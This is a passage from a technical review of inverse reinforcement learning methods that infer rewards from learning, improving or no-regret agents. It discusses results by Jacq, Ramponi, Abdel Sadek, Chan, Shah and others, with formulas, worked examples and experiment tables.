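Jacq and colleagues first checked the theorem in a small deterministic grid with γ = 0.96 and η = 0.3. The learner began with random choices, which scored −19.7, and made one soft improvement, which raised its score to 0.72. The observer knew both policies exactly. From this single change, it computed r̄ and found the best policy for it, which scored 5.68, the maximum and well above the learner's 0.72. It also recovered the true reward up to a small constant by searching for a reward that depended only on the state.

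In a more realistic test, the observer saw only 1,000 state-action pairs after each update. It fitted a policy to each batch, computed r̄ for each change, and looked for a single reward function that could explain all the changes, allowing each its own shaping. It assumed soft policy improvement with η = 0.7, although the true value was 0.3 and only one of the four learners used that rule. The scores are averages over ten runs.

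| Learner | Observer's score | Learner's best score | Updates observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 4.68 ± 0.24 | 4.18 | 3 |
| Soft value iteration | 4.73 ± 0.61 | 3.59 | 20 |
| Q-learning | 3.65 ± 0.78 | 3.99 ± 0.88 | 50 |
| Random steps toward the best policy | 3.95 ± 0.49 | 1.76 ± 2.64 | 10 |

Jacq and colleagues conclude that the observer does at least as well as the learner whatever algorithm the learner uses. For Q-learning, though, the observer's mean is 0.34 lower than the learner's. That gap is small compared with the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence that the observer did worse, but the result doesn't show that the observer gained anything by inferring the reward either. None of the four observers reached 5.68.

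The next tests used simulated robots that learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO holds the policy fixed while it collects experience, which makes each policy easier to estimate. The observer started by copying the learner's last observed policy and then trained on the inferred reward. On a scale where the learner's first observed policy scores 0 and its last scores 1, the observer reached 1.54 with a reaching arm, 1.40 with a running robot called HalfCheetah, and 1.53 with a four-legged one called Ant.

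With the one-legged robot Hopper, the observer scored −0.99, much worse than the learner's first policy. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the robot's frequent early falls misled the observer. A fallen robot stays down, and the observer may have inferred from the time it spent on the ground that being there was its goal. They did not test this explanation.

The other three results are encouraging, because a copy of the learner would have scored about 1. But the learner had stopped early, so the observer could outperform it without reaching expert performance. Jacq and colleagues also initialized the observer's reward function as the logarithm of a policy fitted to the last trajectory, because the method otherwise found poor solutions in large environments. They did not run ordinary IRL on the same last trajectories, so it is unclear how much the earlier trajectories contributed.

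### Learners that follow a gradient

Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, object that people make mistakes as they learn and do not improve steadily. They assume instead that the agent changes its policy in the direction that would raise its expected reward fastest. Too long a step in that direction can still make the agent worse. Many learning algorithms use such gradient steps. There is also some evidence that people learn in a similar way, and researchers have fitted gradient rules to the behavior of mice.

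Let θ be the numbers that determine the agent's policy. Ramponi and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether a car has crashed and how long a trip has taken. If ω is the list of weights, the change in θ at step t is

θₜ₊₁ − θₜ = αₜ·Gₜ·ω,

where αₜ is the learning rate. The matrix Gₜ shows how a small change in each policy parameter would affect the expected total of each feature. The observer can estimate Gₜ from the agent's trajectories without knowing the reward.

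The right-hand side is linear in ω, so the observer can find the weights by least squares, choosing those that minimize the total squared difference between the actual and predicted changes. The solution is

ω = (Σ αₜ²·Gₜᵀ·Gₜ)⁻¹ · Σ αₜ·Gₜᵀ·(θₜ₊₁ − θₜ).

The inverse exists only if the steps provide separate information about every feature. If two features always rise and fall together, for example, the observer cannot tell which one the agent cares about.

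Suppose a viewer chooses a thriller with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)) and values thrillers at ω and comedies at 0. The expected reward is ωp, and its gradient in θ is ωp(1 − p), which equals 0.25ω at θ = 0. If the learning rate α is 0.4 and θ rises by 0.1, the observer divides 0.1 by 0.4 × 0.25 and infers that ω = 1.

If the learning rate is unknown, the observer learns only that αω = 0.4. A longer record doesn't help, because α and ω affect every step only through their product. In the earlier bandit example, by contrast, the observer could separate the learning rate from the size of the reward after two rewards. With several features, the observer can still infer their relative weights.

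Ramponi and colleagues also allow a different unknown learning rate at every step. Their algorithm, LOGEL, alternates between finding the best weights for the current learning rates and the best learning rates for the current weights. The observer can then use only the direction of each step. In the example, any positive ω fits every rise in θ, so the observer learns that the viewer prefers thrillers but not by how much. The observer can infer this preference only because LOGEL requires learning rates to be positive, since a negative learning rate would make the reversed reading possible again.

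### How accurate are the inferred weights?

When the observer knows the policies and learning rates but must estimate G from n trajectories per policy, Ramponi and colleagues prove that the error in the weights is, with high probability, at most of order

(M/λ)·√(dq/n)·[√(log(dq)/m) + √(dq)],

leaving out a factor for the confidence level. Here m is the number of learning steps, d the number of policy parameters and q the number of reward weights. M limits the size of G, and λ is small when the steps barely distinguish some features. Quadrupling the trajectories per policy halves the bound. Observing more steps shrinks only the first term in the brackets, so by this bound a long record of a learner cannot fully make up for seeing little of each policy.

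They prove a second bound for an observer who must also estimate the policies. It covers a single learning step and a simple class of policies, and the error again shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

In a grid with five kinds of area, LOGEL needed only one learning step to recover the weights when the observer had plenty of trajectories. With only five trajectories per policy, more steps improved the estimated weights, and the remaining error had little visible effect. LOGEL also recovered the weights of learners that used Q-learning, soft policy improvement and soft value iteration. Jacq and colleagues' method failed on a gradient learner and needed more steps than LOGEL for two of the other three learners.

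LOGEL also succeeded with the Hopper robot, but on the reaching arm its inferred reward led to slower learning. Ramponi and colleagues used updates 10 to 20 in these tests because the earlier ones were too noisy. They also tried T-REX, which learns rewards from trajectories ranked from worst to best, and ranked the trajectories by their order in time. This is close to assuming only that later behavior is better. T-REX did fairly well on Hopper, though not as well as LOGEL, and failed on the arm.

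Reviewers were less sure what the robot tests showed. One NeurIPS reviewer of *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) pointed out that LOGEL was given a short list of informative features, whereas the competing method had to learn its reward with a neural network. For Hopper, the features were the distance moved and the size of the action. The reviewer thought this could easily explain the difference in results. The objection is serious, because choosing those features rules out most of the wrong answers in advance. Two reviewers also wondered how training on the inferred Hopper reward could produce better results than training on the true one.

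A driving simulation shows why a good score is not enough. A car had to join a road where other traffic had right of way, and its reward depended almost entirely on avoiding crashes. Ramponi and colleagues describe the recovered weights as quite similar to the real ones, and crashes do dominate both sets. But crashes count about 590 times as much as time in the true weights and only about 24 times as much in the recovered ones. A car that used the recovered weights would accept a far higher risk of crashing to save time.

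### Estimating policies from a few trajectories

These methods require the agent's policy at each stage, but a learner may produce only one trajectory before its policy changes again. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) use bundle behavior cloning, which groups consecutive trajectories and fits one policy to each group as if the agent had not changed within it. They use the differences between the fitted policies in place of the agent's parameter changes, and train a neural network to learn the reward that best explains them. The reward no longer has to be a weighted sum of known features, but the learning rate must be small and known to the observer.

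Larger bundles contain more data but mix together policies that differ more. Suppose a bundle contains B trajectories of T steps each, and the choice probabilities change by at most ε from one trajectory to the next. Sivakumar and colleagues bound the expected squared error of the fitted policy by

4γ(B − 1)ε/(1 − γ) + 4 ln(N/δ)/(BT) + 2ε²(B − 1)²,

where N is the number of policies the observer considers and δ sets the confidence level. The middle term falls as the bundle grows and the other two rise, so some bundle size minimizes the bound.

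The bound is very loose, though. The error cannot exceed 1, but with the experiment's values of B = 15 and γ = 0.999, the first term alone is above 1 unless ε is less than about 0.00002. At that rate, the agent's choice probabilities could shift by at most 9 percentage points over all 5,000 trajectories. An agent that learns to cross a grid efficiently must change more than that, so the support for the method comes from the experiment, not the theorem.

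The agent in that experiment learned to reach the corner of a 7 × 7 grid in trajectories of 15 steps. A new agent trained on the inferred reward earned 57.8 on average, compared with 57.5 for one trained on the true reward. The first 750 trajectories were enough to infer the rough shape of the reward function. Estimates varied most for squares the agent seldom visited.

Different settings of a neural network can also produce the same policy, so changes in the fitted parameters may not match changes in the agent's own. A NeurIPS reviewer had raised this problem about LOGEL. Sivakumar and colleagues reduce it by starting each fit from the previous one and using only the network's last layer. When the observer's network had 8 or 24 hidden units instead of the agent's 16, the results were just as good, but with 32 the average reward fell to 46.9.

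### Methods from 2025 and 2026

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) also reconstructs gradients from changes in a learner's parameters, but assumes nothing about the form of the reward. The observer watches many gradient learners that start from random points. In effect, it adds up their gradients, giving nearby ones more weight than distant ones, to map how expected reward varies with the parameters. This is like mapping a hill from measurements of its slope. The algorithm can also track a reward function that changes over time.

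The observer does not know the learners' step size, so it recovers expected reward only up to a constant factor, as in the thriller example. It also learns how good each parameter setting is, but not which states or actions the agent values. Krishnamurthy proves that the method works as the amount of data grows without limit, and leaves analyzing finite records to future work.

Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, change the target of the inference. They try to recover what the learner currently believes about the rewards, since those beliefs determine its choices and may be wrong. Their learners choose each arm with a probability that depends on its estimated mean reward μ and on the learner's uncertainty σ:

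q = v((μ − κ)/σ).

The function v is increasing, and κ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the observer knows the learner's initial uncertainty and the noise in the rewards, it can calculate σ from the number of times the learner has pulled each arm. It can then apply the inverse of v to the choice probabilities to get the differences between the learner's estimates.

This calculation becomes unstable as the learner settles on one arm. Suppose there are two arms, σ is 0.5 for both and v is the normal distribution function. If the observer puts the probability of choosing the first arm at 51% when it is really 50%, its estimate of the gap is off by 0.025. If it puts the probability at 99% when it is 98%, the error is 0.27, about eleven times as large. The logarithm in Jacq and colleagues' formula causes a similar problem for actions the agent rarely takes.

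The observer also has to estimate the probabilities. In simulations with four arms and 20,000 rounds, Petriconi and colleagues let the learner update only after batches of 500, 1,000 or 2,000 choices. Their theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that every estimate is within about 9 percentage points of the truth for batches of 500, and within about 4 points for batches of 2,000, but with the larger batches the learner updates only ten times. Few people would make 500 choices before learning anything, so this approach suits software better than film viewers.

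An observer may also be able to influence the agents. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025), a principal offers players payments that depend on their actions and infers their preferences from how they respond.

### Learners that explore, forget, get worse or form habits

An agent that changes its policy and then changes it back cannot have improved both times under any reward function. Exploration can produce this pattern. A viewer who usually watches comedies may spend a week on thrillers to see what they are like, and then return to comedies. The entropy bonus does not explain this behavior, because it rewards random choices regardless of the information they provide. But the observer can at least tell from such a reversal that the assumption has failed. Krishnamurthy describes a related test from economics, which checks whether a consumer's purchases contain cycles that no stable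 preference could produce.

Other learners get worse by overcorrecting. Suppose the target is at position 1, and a darts player aims first at 0 and then at 2.4, so the miss grows from 1 to 1.4. An observer who assumes that the second throw was better will infer that the target is closer to 2.4 than to 0, which puts it beyond 1.2 and rules out the true position. An observer who assumes that the player took a gradient step will correctly infer that the target is to the right of 0. If the player then moves back to the left, this observer can also infer that the target is to the left of 2.4.

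Bad luck can also make a learner's policy worse. After one dull thriller, a viewer may sensibly lower their estimate of the genre and choose comedies, even if thrillers are better on average. The new policy looks better by the viewer's estimates but has a lower expected reward. Jacq and colleagues assume that each change raises the expected reward. Petriconi and colleagues avoid the problem by trying to recover only the estimates.

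Forgetting affects the methods differently. Suppose a viewer chooses thrillers 90% of the time before a long break and 80% afterward, because some of what they learned has faded. Jacq and colleagues' formula gives thrillers an advantage of η ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39η, which correctly makes them the favorite. The gradient method wrongly makes comedies the favorite, because the viewer has moved toward them.

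A third rule also gets this case wrong. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes an update that penalizes an agent for departing from a reference policy, then inverts that update to get a reward based on the logarithm of the ratio of the new policy to the reference. If the reference is the agent's previous policy, the result here is η ln(4/9) = −0.81η, an advantage for comedies.

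But suppose the viewer has only just joined the service. They chose comedies 90% of the time at first because a friend had praised them, and now choose them 80% of the time as they discover that they prefer thrillers. In this case, the gradient method and the log-ratio rule correctly identify the preference for thrillers, while Jacq and colleagues' formula wrongly indicates a preference for comedies. The formula assumes that the agent completes each improvement in one step, so with a single state it depends only on the final policy, which still favors comedies here because the viewer learns slowly.

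Habits are harder to detect than any of these. Suppose a viewer enjoys both genres equally but tends to repeat earlier choices, and the share of thrillers rises steadily from 50% to 80%. The record contains no reversals, and all three methods infer a preference for thrillers. If the habit had formed around a genre the viewer enjoys less, the methods would get the preference backward. An observer who assumes improvement would make a similar mistake with the manipulative advertisement that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, concluding that the advertisement helped the buyer because the purchase came after it.

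Detecting a habit requires other evidence, such as the outcomes of the viewer's choices. Sugawara and Katahira used outcomes to separate habits from learning, but they knew which outcomes counted as rewards. Detours and temporary lapses are easier to allow for. Abdel Sadek and colleagues allow for both by assuming only that the learner's average regret approaches zero over time.

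## Assuming only that the agent eventually does well

The methods of the last section interpret every change in behavior, so detours and lapses mislead them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask how much an observer can infer if it assumes only that the agent does well in the long run. They define "doing well" in two ways, with very different results. In their model, the agent sees the reward of each action it takes, while the observer sees only states and actions. Before each round, the observer guesses the reward function, and its errors add up over all T rounds.

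### An agent whose average regret vanishes

With a single state, the reward function R gives each action a number, here between 0 and 1. An agent is no-regret if

T·max R(a) − Σ R(aₜ) ≤ f(T),

where aₜ is the action in round t and f(T) grows more slowly than T. The average regret per round then goes to zero. If f(T) = √T, for example, the average is at most 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000.

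This assumption limits the agent's total loss but not how it learns. A film viewer may spend a week exploring, or get worse and recover, as long as the total loss stays within f(T). If the viewer picks a genre n times, that genre can be at most f(T)/n worse than the best one. Suppose f(T) = 100 and the viewer picks thrillers on 8,000 of 10,000 evenings. Thrillers are then within 0.0125 of the best genre. For a genre picked 20 times, the bound is 5, which rules out nothing on a scale from 0 to 1.

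The assumption rules out a viewer who strongly prefers comedies, because that viewer would lose a lot on each of the 8,000 evenings. But it allows a viewer who values all genres equally and so has no regret. The assumption that every change is an improvement excluded that explanation.

### Copying the last choice

One way to score the observer is by the reward an assistant would lose by acting on its guesses. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a very simple strategy does well on this measure. In each round, the observer guesses that the agent's previous action is worth 1 and every other action is worth 0. An assistant acting on this guess repeats the previous action, so its total loss is

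[max R(a) − R(b)] + Σ [max R(a) − R(aₜ₋₁)], where the sum runs from t = 2 to T

and b is an arbitrary guess for the first round. The first bracket is at most 1. The sum is the agent's own regret over its first T − 1 rounds, which cannot exceed its regret over all T. The observer's loss is therefore at most 1 + f(T). If thrillers are worth 1 and comedies 0, and the viewer picks 13 comedies in 100 evenings, the assistant loses at most 14.

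The observer does not need to know f or the learning rule because it copies the agent one round late. Its guess is essentially the reward function in Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair, which rewards the agent only for doing what it does. The guarantee does not imply that the assistant will do better than the agent.

Copying also fails when the options change. If the film service withdraws its thrillers, the observer's guess gives comedies and documentaries both a value of 0, even if the viewer much prefers one. Guo and colleagues make the same objection to imitation in general, noting that a change in the environment's transitions can change the best policy.

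For several states, Abdel Sadek and colleagues state a similar bound, |S| + f(T), where |S| is the number of states and the observer copies the agent's last action in each one. Their one-sentence argument overlooks mistakes that cannot be undone. Suppose the agent starts in front of two doors, one leading to a room worth 1 per round forever and the other to a room worth 0. An agent that picks the good door has no regret, so with three states the stated bound is 3. But the observer has to guess before seeing any action, and if it picks the bad door, it loses T − 1. The result therefore also requires, at least, that early mistakes be reversible.

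### Why the rest of the reward function stays hidden

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can recover the reward function of every no-regret agent. In their argument, there are two actions and the agent always takes the first. It has no regret whether the rewards are (1, 0) or (0.5, 0.5). The distance between these two reward functions is √0.5, or about 0.71, so by the triangle inequality, the distances from any guess to each of them add up to at least 0.71. For at least one of them, the observer's average error per round is therefore at least 0.35, however long it watches. The paper also extends the result to an observer that tries to recover only the Boltzmann policy implied by the rewards.

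Requiring the agent to do well whatever the rewards does not solve the problem. It rules out this agent, which would have done badly if the second action had been better. But Guo and colleagues point out that an agent that explores at random before committing to one arm can keep its regret to order T^(2/3) in any bandit, and its choices still reveal only which arm it judged best.

### Bidders who face known prices

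The observer can infer more from the no-regret assumption when it knows what other actions would have led to. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (2015) applies the assumption to advertisers who bid repeatedly for space beside search results. The observer knows the auction rules, so it can calculate how many clicks any other bid would have won and what they would have cost. It does not know the value of a click, v, or the advertiser's regret, r.

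*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) uses one linear inequality for each alternative bid to describe the possible pairs of v, the advertiser's value per click, and r, its regret. The value of the extra clicks minus their extra cost must not exceed r. Suppose a higher bid would have won 50 more clicks for 200 more coins, and a lower bid would have won 40 fewer clicks for 120 fewer coins. If the advertiser has no regret, 50v − 200 ≤ 0 and 120 − 40v ≤ 0, so a click is worth between 3 and 4 coins. If its regret could be up to 20 coins, the range widens to 2.5 to 4.4 coins.

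*An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (Nisan and Noti, 2016) tested this approach on 120 people with randomly assigned values. Groups of five bid in 1,500 simulated auctions over 25 minutes. Regret fell with practice, but not equally for everyone. In the second half, players with the highest value lost less than 6% of what the best fixed bid would have earned, while players with the lowest lost more than 50%. Low-value players kept bidding too much, perhaps because bidding sensibly meant ending up in the worst positions.

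Nisan and Noti estimated each player's value as the one that would give that player the least regret. The typical error was 23% under one pricing rule and 26% under the other, about as good as methods that assume the players have reached an equilibrium. But under the second rule, the estimates for the lowest-value players were on average 37% too high. These players overbid, which made their values look higher than they were, so the assumption that players eventually do well was least reliable for them.

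### An agent whose choices stay noisy

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider an agent that continues to take every action from time to time. In round t it has an estimate R̂ₜ(a) of each action's reward and chooses by the Boltzmann formula with a fixed β. They assume that the estimates converge to the true rewards, in the sense that the largest error in each round, summed over T rounds, is at most f(T), which again grows more slowly than T.

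This assumption is not a weaker version of the no-regret assumption. If thrillers are worth 1 more than comedies and β = 2, the agent picks comedies 12% of the time even after it has learned the rewards perfectly. It keeps losing an average of 0.12 per evening, so it is not a no-regret agent. But the observer can infer how much better the agent considers thrillers from how often it picks comedies.

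The observer can use an averaging strategy. It counts how often the agent has taken each action so far and finds the rewards that would make a settled Boltzmann agent choose with those frequencies. If p(a) is the frequency of action a, the difference between two rewards is

R(a) − R(b) = (1/β)·ln[p(a)/p(b)].

Suppose β = 2 and a viewer has picked 60 thrillers, 30 comedies and 10 documentaries. Thrillers are then worth ln(2)/2 = 0.35 more than comedies, and comedies are worth ln(3)/2 = 0.55 more than documentaries. Only the differences matter, so the observer can make the rewards sum to zero, which gives 0.41, 0.07 and −0.48.

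The strategy ignores the order of the choices, so early choices distort the estimate until later ones outnumber them. In the table, thrillers are worth 1 more than comedies and β = 2. The viewer chooses at random for 100 evenings and then switches at once to the correct Boltzmann policy. The figures use expected frequencies, so they leave out chance variation.

| Evenings observed | Share of thrillers | Inferred difference (true value 1) |
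|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 0 |
| 200 | 69% | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 84% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 88% | 0.98 |

An observer that dropped the first 100 evenings would get the right answer much sooner, but it would have to know when the viewer stopped learning.

### The error bound

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the largest error in the observer's guess at round t is at most

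(2/(β·κₜ))·√(2 ln(2K(T − 1)/ε)/(t − 1)) + (1/κₜ)·f(t − 1)/(t − 1),

where K is the number of actions. They add these errors up from the first round by which the agent has tried every action.

The square-root term is the observer's sampling error. Observed frequencies differ by chance from the agent's choice probabilities, by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√t. The other term comes from the agent's mistakes, because f(t − 1)/(t − 1) bounds the average error in its estimates so far. If f(t) = √t, both terms go to zero, but the sampling error shrinks slightly more slowly because of the logarithm.

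Both terms are divided by κₜ, the smallest probability of any action, either in the record so far or under the agent's final policy. Rarely chosen actions therefore make both terms larger because, as in Jacq and colleagues' formula, taking logarithms magnifies small errors in the frequencies of these actions. This effect grows quickly as the agent becomes more consistent. If β were 10 in the film example, a settled viewer would pick a comedy about once in 22,000 evenings, and the guarantee might not begin until then.

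The bound is also loose. For the viewer in the table, with ε = 0.05, it allows an error of 0.48 after 10,000 evenings, which is almost as large as the true rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 (scaled to add up to zero). The actual error from the viewer's early learning is about 0.01.

The observer must know β in advance, because they cannot separate it from the size of the rewards using choices alone. The agent's choices must also settle at the right noisy policy, so a lasting habit would again look like a preference. Some learners never settle. For example, a Q-learner with a fixed learning rate keeps changing its estimates if its rewards vary at random. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the model also suits people poorly because it requires the agent to end up with perfect estimates.

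With several states, the observer applies the same strategy in each state, giving more weight to states the agent visits often. It recovers the differences between Q-values within each state but not their overall level, so the reward-shaping ambiguity remains.

Petriconi and colleagues relax a different requirement, that the observer know exactly how the agent turns estimates into choices. Their observer inverts a reference rule, so its error depends on how much the agent's choice probabilities and beliefs differ from those of a reference learner with the same history. They tested it on agents that used three other rules, including Thompson sampling, which picks each arm with the probability the agent assigns to that arm being the best. The observer knew the agent's exact choice probabilities and used only rounds in which the chosen arm and the agent's most-pulled arm each had a probability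 of at least 40%, which become rare as the agent settles on one arm.

### What remains open

The table summarizes what Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove and conjecture.

| What the observer wants to know | No-regret agent | Boltzmann agent with converging estimates |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Possible, by copying | Conjectured |
| The Boltzmann policy for the true rewards | Impossible | Conjectured |
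| The rewards, or Q-values if there are several states | Impossible | Possible, by averaging |

Only the hardest goal in the last column has a proof, but a weaker form of the other two follows from it when there is one state. If every estimated reward is within x of the truth, acting on the estimates loses at most 2x in reward per round. The resulting bound still includes the penalty for rarely chosen actions, which the conjectures would remove. The conjectures are that some method can keep the total KL divergence between the guessed and true Boltzmann policies to order β√(KT) with one state, and to β√T times a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions with several. Neither bound depends on how fast the agent learns, so both presumably need an agent that learns quickly enough, since the observer cannot learn what the agent has not yet discovered.

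Abdel Sadek and colleagues add that a method with total KL divergence f(T) would also find the best action with a loss of order f(T). Their printed proof gives only order √(T·f(T)), because KL divergence shrinks with the square of a small error. If the conjecture for one state is true, this bound is of order T^(3/4), so the average loss still goes to zero as T grows.

### Helping instead of watching

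An observer who can act may succeed when watching alone would fail. In the assistive bandit of Chan and colleagues, a person suggests an arm in each round, and a helper sees the suggestion and decides which arm to pull. Both know which arm was pulled, but only the person sees the reward. Because the helper chooses the arm, it can give the person experience that they would not have sought. For example, if one dull thriller has put a viewer off the genre, a streaming service can play a few more and see whether the viewer starts asking for them.

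The main positive result assumes only that the person suggests the arm with the best average so far more often than any other. The helper pulls every arm occasionally, less and less often but without ever stopping, and otherwise pulls the arm the person has suggested most often. The occasional pulls make the person's averages converge to their true values, so the best arm eventually becomes the one they have suggested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair's average regret then goes to zero.

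Without those occasional pulls, the helper can make things worse. Suppose one of two arms has a known value, and the person always suggests the arm that looks best. After bad luck with the unknown arm, the person may suggest the known one. Once the helper agrees, neither of them will ever try the unknown arm again.

A person who learns badly can also be easy to help. Someone who follows win-stay-lose-shift never stops returning to bad arms, but a helper who knows this rule can work out the rewards and use them to run the best possible bandit strategy. A helper can't do well, though, if the person's suggestions contain too little information. Chan and colleagues show that, with four arms, a helper who is wrong at most 10% of the time must have received at least 0.8 bits of information about which arm is best.

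An experiment with four arms and 50 rounds tested these ideas by training a neural network to help each kind of simulated learner. With help, the win-stay-lose-shift learner's regret fell to 3.5, close to the best unassisted learner's 3.2. The table shows how much total reward changed under different assumptions about the learner.

| Actual learner | Helper has the correct model | Helper assumes a mostly greedy learner | Helper assumes a settled agent |
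|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly greedy, sometimes random | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit, a model of human choice | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index, a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

A helper that modeled the learner as mostly greedy helped all four of the weaker learners, so the helper did not always need the learner's exact rule. But other wrong models of learning often did harm. For example, a helper that modeled the mostly greedy learner as using Thompson sampling left it 2.18 worse off. All the learners were simulated, and Chan and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work.

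The reversed explanation predicts the same suggestions whichever arms the helper pulls, so choosing the arms does not rule it out. The helper succeeds only because it assumes that people tend to suggest what they like.

Later work changes what the helper can see or do. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the helper sees the reward after each round, and the person's preferences are private and may change over time. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) considers robots that can change what a person wants, such as which tray to put an object on. A helper that can do this could appear to succeed by steering people toward goals that are easier to satisfy, much like the manipulative advertisement in Armstrong and Mindermann's example.

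An observer who can pay the agent can avoid the impossibility result for no-regret agents. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, a principal adds a payment to each action. After every round, it lowers the payment for actions the agent chooses and raises the others, keeping the total fixed. The average payments approach values that make the agent indifferent between the actions. If a viewer values thrillers at 0.8 and comedies at 0.2, the average payments approach 0.7 for thrillers and 1.3 for comedies. The difference of 0.6 is how much more the viewer values thrillers.

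This method works for any no-regret agent, and the number of rounds needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error. Raising one payment until the agent switches would not work, because the agent also responds to past payments. If it has so far done better than any fixed action would have, it can choose badly for a while and still count as no-regret. The method is expensive because the total payment grows in proportion to the number of rounds. It also assumes that the principal knows what a payment is worth to the agent, so it would give the wrong answer if the agent disliked being paid.

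## Assuming one planner across tasks, or some known rewards

An observer who cannot steer or pay the agent may still be able to watch it pursue different goals. Someone who underestimates how long a paper will take to write probably also underestimates how long it takes to pack for a trip. If such biases stay the same while the goals vary, the observer can study them in one task and correct for them in another. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) test this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Their motivating example is a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. An observer who attributes this to impatience might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, when the student only misjudged the time.

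### What a shared planner rules out

Shah and colleagues write the planner as D(w, r), where w describes the world and r is the reward function. They assume the agent uses the same D in sufficiently similar worlds.

Assuming one planner across tasks rules out some of the degenerate explanations from the impossibility theorem. Suppose a viewer picks thrillers when alone and cartoons when a child is present, on the same film service. If the world is the same on both evenings, a planner that ignores the reward would return the same policy both times, so it cannot explain the difference. But if every task takes place in a different world, a single planner could ignore the reward and list a policy for each world. The observer therefore also has to assume that the planner is simple. In an interview with Filan (2020), Rohin Shah said he could not formally define "the same planner". In the code,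 the
 term meant using one neural network for all the tasks, because such networks tend toward simple functions.

Assuming a simple planner shared across tasks does not rule out the reversed explanation, because reversing both the planner and every task's reward function gives the same policies. For example, a viewer who picks thrillers on one service and documentaries on another could be choosing either their favorite genre on each service or their least favorite on each.

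Shah and colleagues tested two ways of excluding this explanation: assuming that the agent is close to optimal, and assuming that the observer knows the agent's reward function in some of the tasks. If the observer knows that the viewer likes thrillers, it can reject "choose the worst" on the first service. It can then reject it on the other services too, because it assumes the viewer uses the same planner on all of them.

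### A planner made from a neural network

The method needs a planner that the observer can adjust a little at a time. Shah and colleagues used a value iteration network, which imitates a standard algorithm for finding the best policy. Value iteration starts with a value of zero for every state and repeats two steps:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·Σ T(s′ | s, a)·V(s′) and V(s) = max Q(s, a), where the sum is over next states s′ and the maximum is over actions a.

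On a grid, an agent can only move to a neighboring square, so the network can compute the sum by applying the same small set of weights around every square. It then takes the maximum over actions and repeats the process ten times. Training can change the weights, so the network can represent an agent that, for example, underestimates how often it slips.

The observer can calculate how a small change in the planner's weights or the reward would alter the predicted actions. It can therefore train the planner with the reward fixed, train the reward with the planner fixed, or train both together. In each case, it reduces the mismatch between the predicted and observed policies.

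When the observer knows the rewards for some tasks, it trains the planner on those tasks and freezes the weights. Then, for each remaining task, it searches for the reward function that makes the frozen planner reproduce the agent's policy.

Without known rewards, the observer relies on the agent being close to optimal:

1. Generate random worlds and reward functions, and compute the best policy for each.
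2. Train the planner to reproduce these policies, so that it starts out nearly optimal.
3. Hold the planner fixed and find reward functions that fit the real agent's policies.
4. Starting from these weights and rewards, train both together on the agent's policies.

The last step lets the planner move away from optimality to fit the agent's biases, but the procedure doesn't specify how far. Filan objected that the distance depends on incidental details such as training length and step size, and suggested penalizing the planner for its distance from the optimal one. Shah agreed that this seemed better, and said he had used initialization because it was the first approach he thought of.

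### Twelve simulated agents

The agents moved around 14 × 14 grids in which seven squares had positive or negative rewards, and they sometimes moved sideways instead of in the direction they chose. One agent was optimal and five had a bias.

Two of the biased agents discounted the future hyperbolically, as a person does who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but takes the $100 once day 30 arrives. The naive version did not foresee this change of mind, so it set out for a large reward but stopped at a smaller one on the way. The sophisticated version foresaw the temptation and took a longer, more dangerous route to avoid it. An overconfident agent overestimated the chance that its moves would go as intended and walked close to penalties, while an underconfident agent made wide detours around them. The myopic agent planned only a few steps ahead, so it did not take distant rewards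 into account.

Each of the six agents also had a noisy version that chose actions by the Boltzmann formula. The observer received 8,000 policies per agent. In the setting with some known rewards, it also received the rewards for 7,000 tasks and had to infer the other 1,000. For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate either optimal or Boltzmann-rational agents and then froze it. They also tried exact value iteration, smoothed so that the observer could adjust the reward through it.

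They scored each inferred reward function by planning optimally with it and measuring the true reward obtained as a percentage of the maximum. The table averages their results over the agents with and without noise.

| Observer's planner | Six agents without noise | Six noisy agents | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimality | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann rationality | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
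| Network, learned from known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network, learned from an optimal start | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Network, learned from a random start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact, assumes near-optimality | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Both successful learning methods beat both fixed assumptions on average. Most of that advantage came from adapting to noise, because on agents without noise the methods did no better than the network that assumed optimality. The noisy time-inconsistent agents provide the clearest evidence that an observer can learn a bias. On these agents, the observer scored about 99% with known rewards, while the network that assumed Boltzmann rationality scored 75–77%. Learning the planner without known rewards gave no real improvement, at 76–77%.

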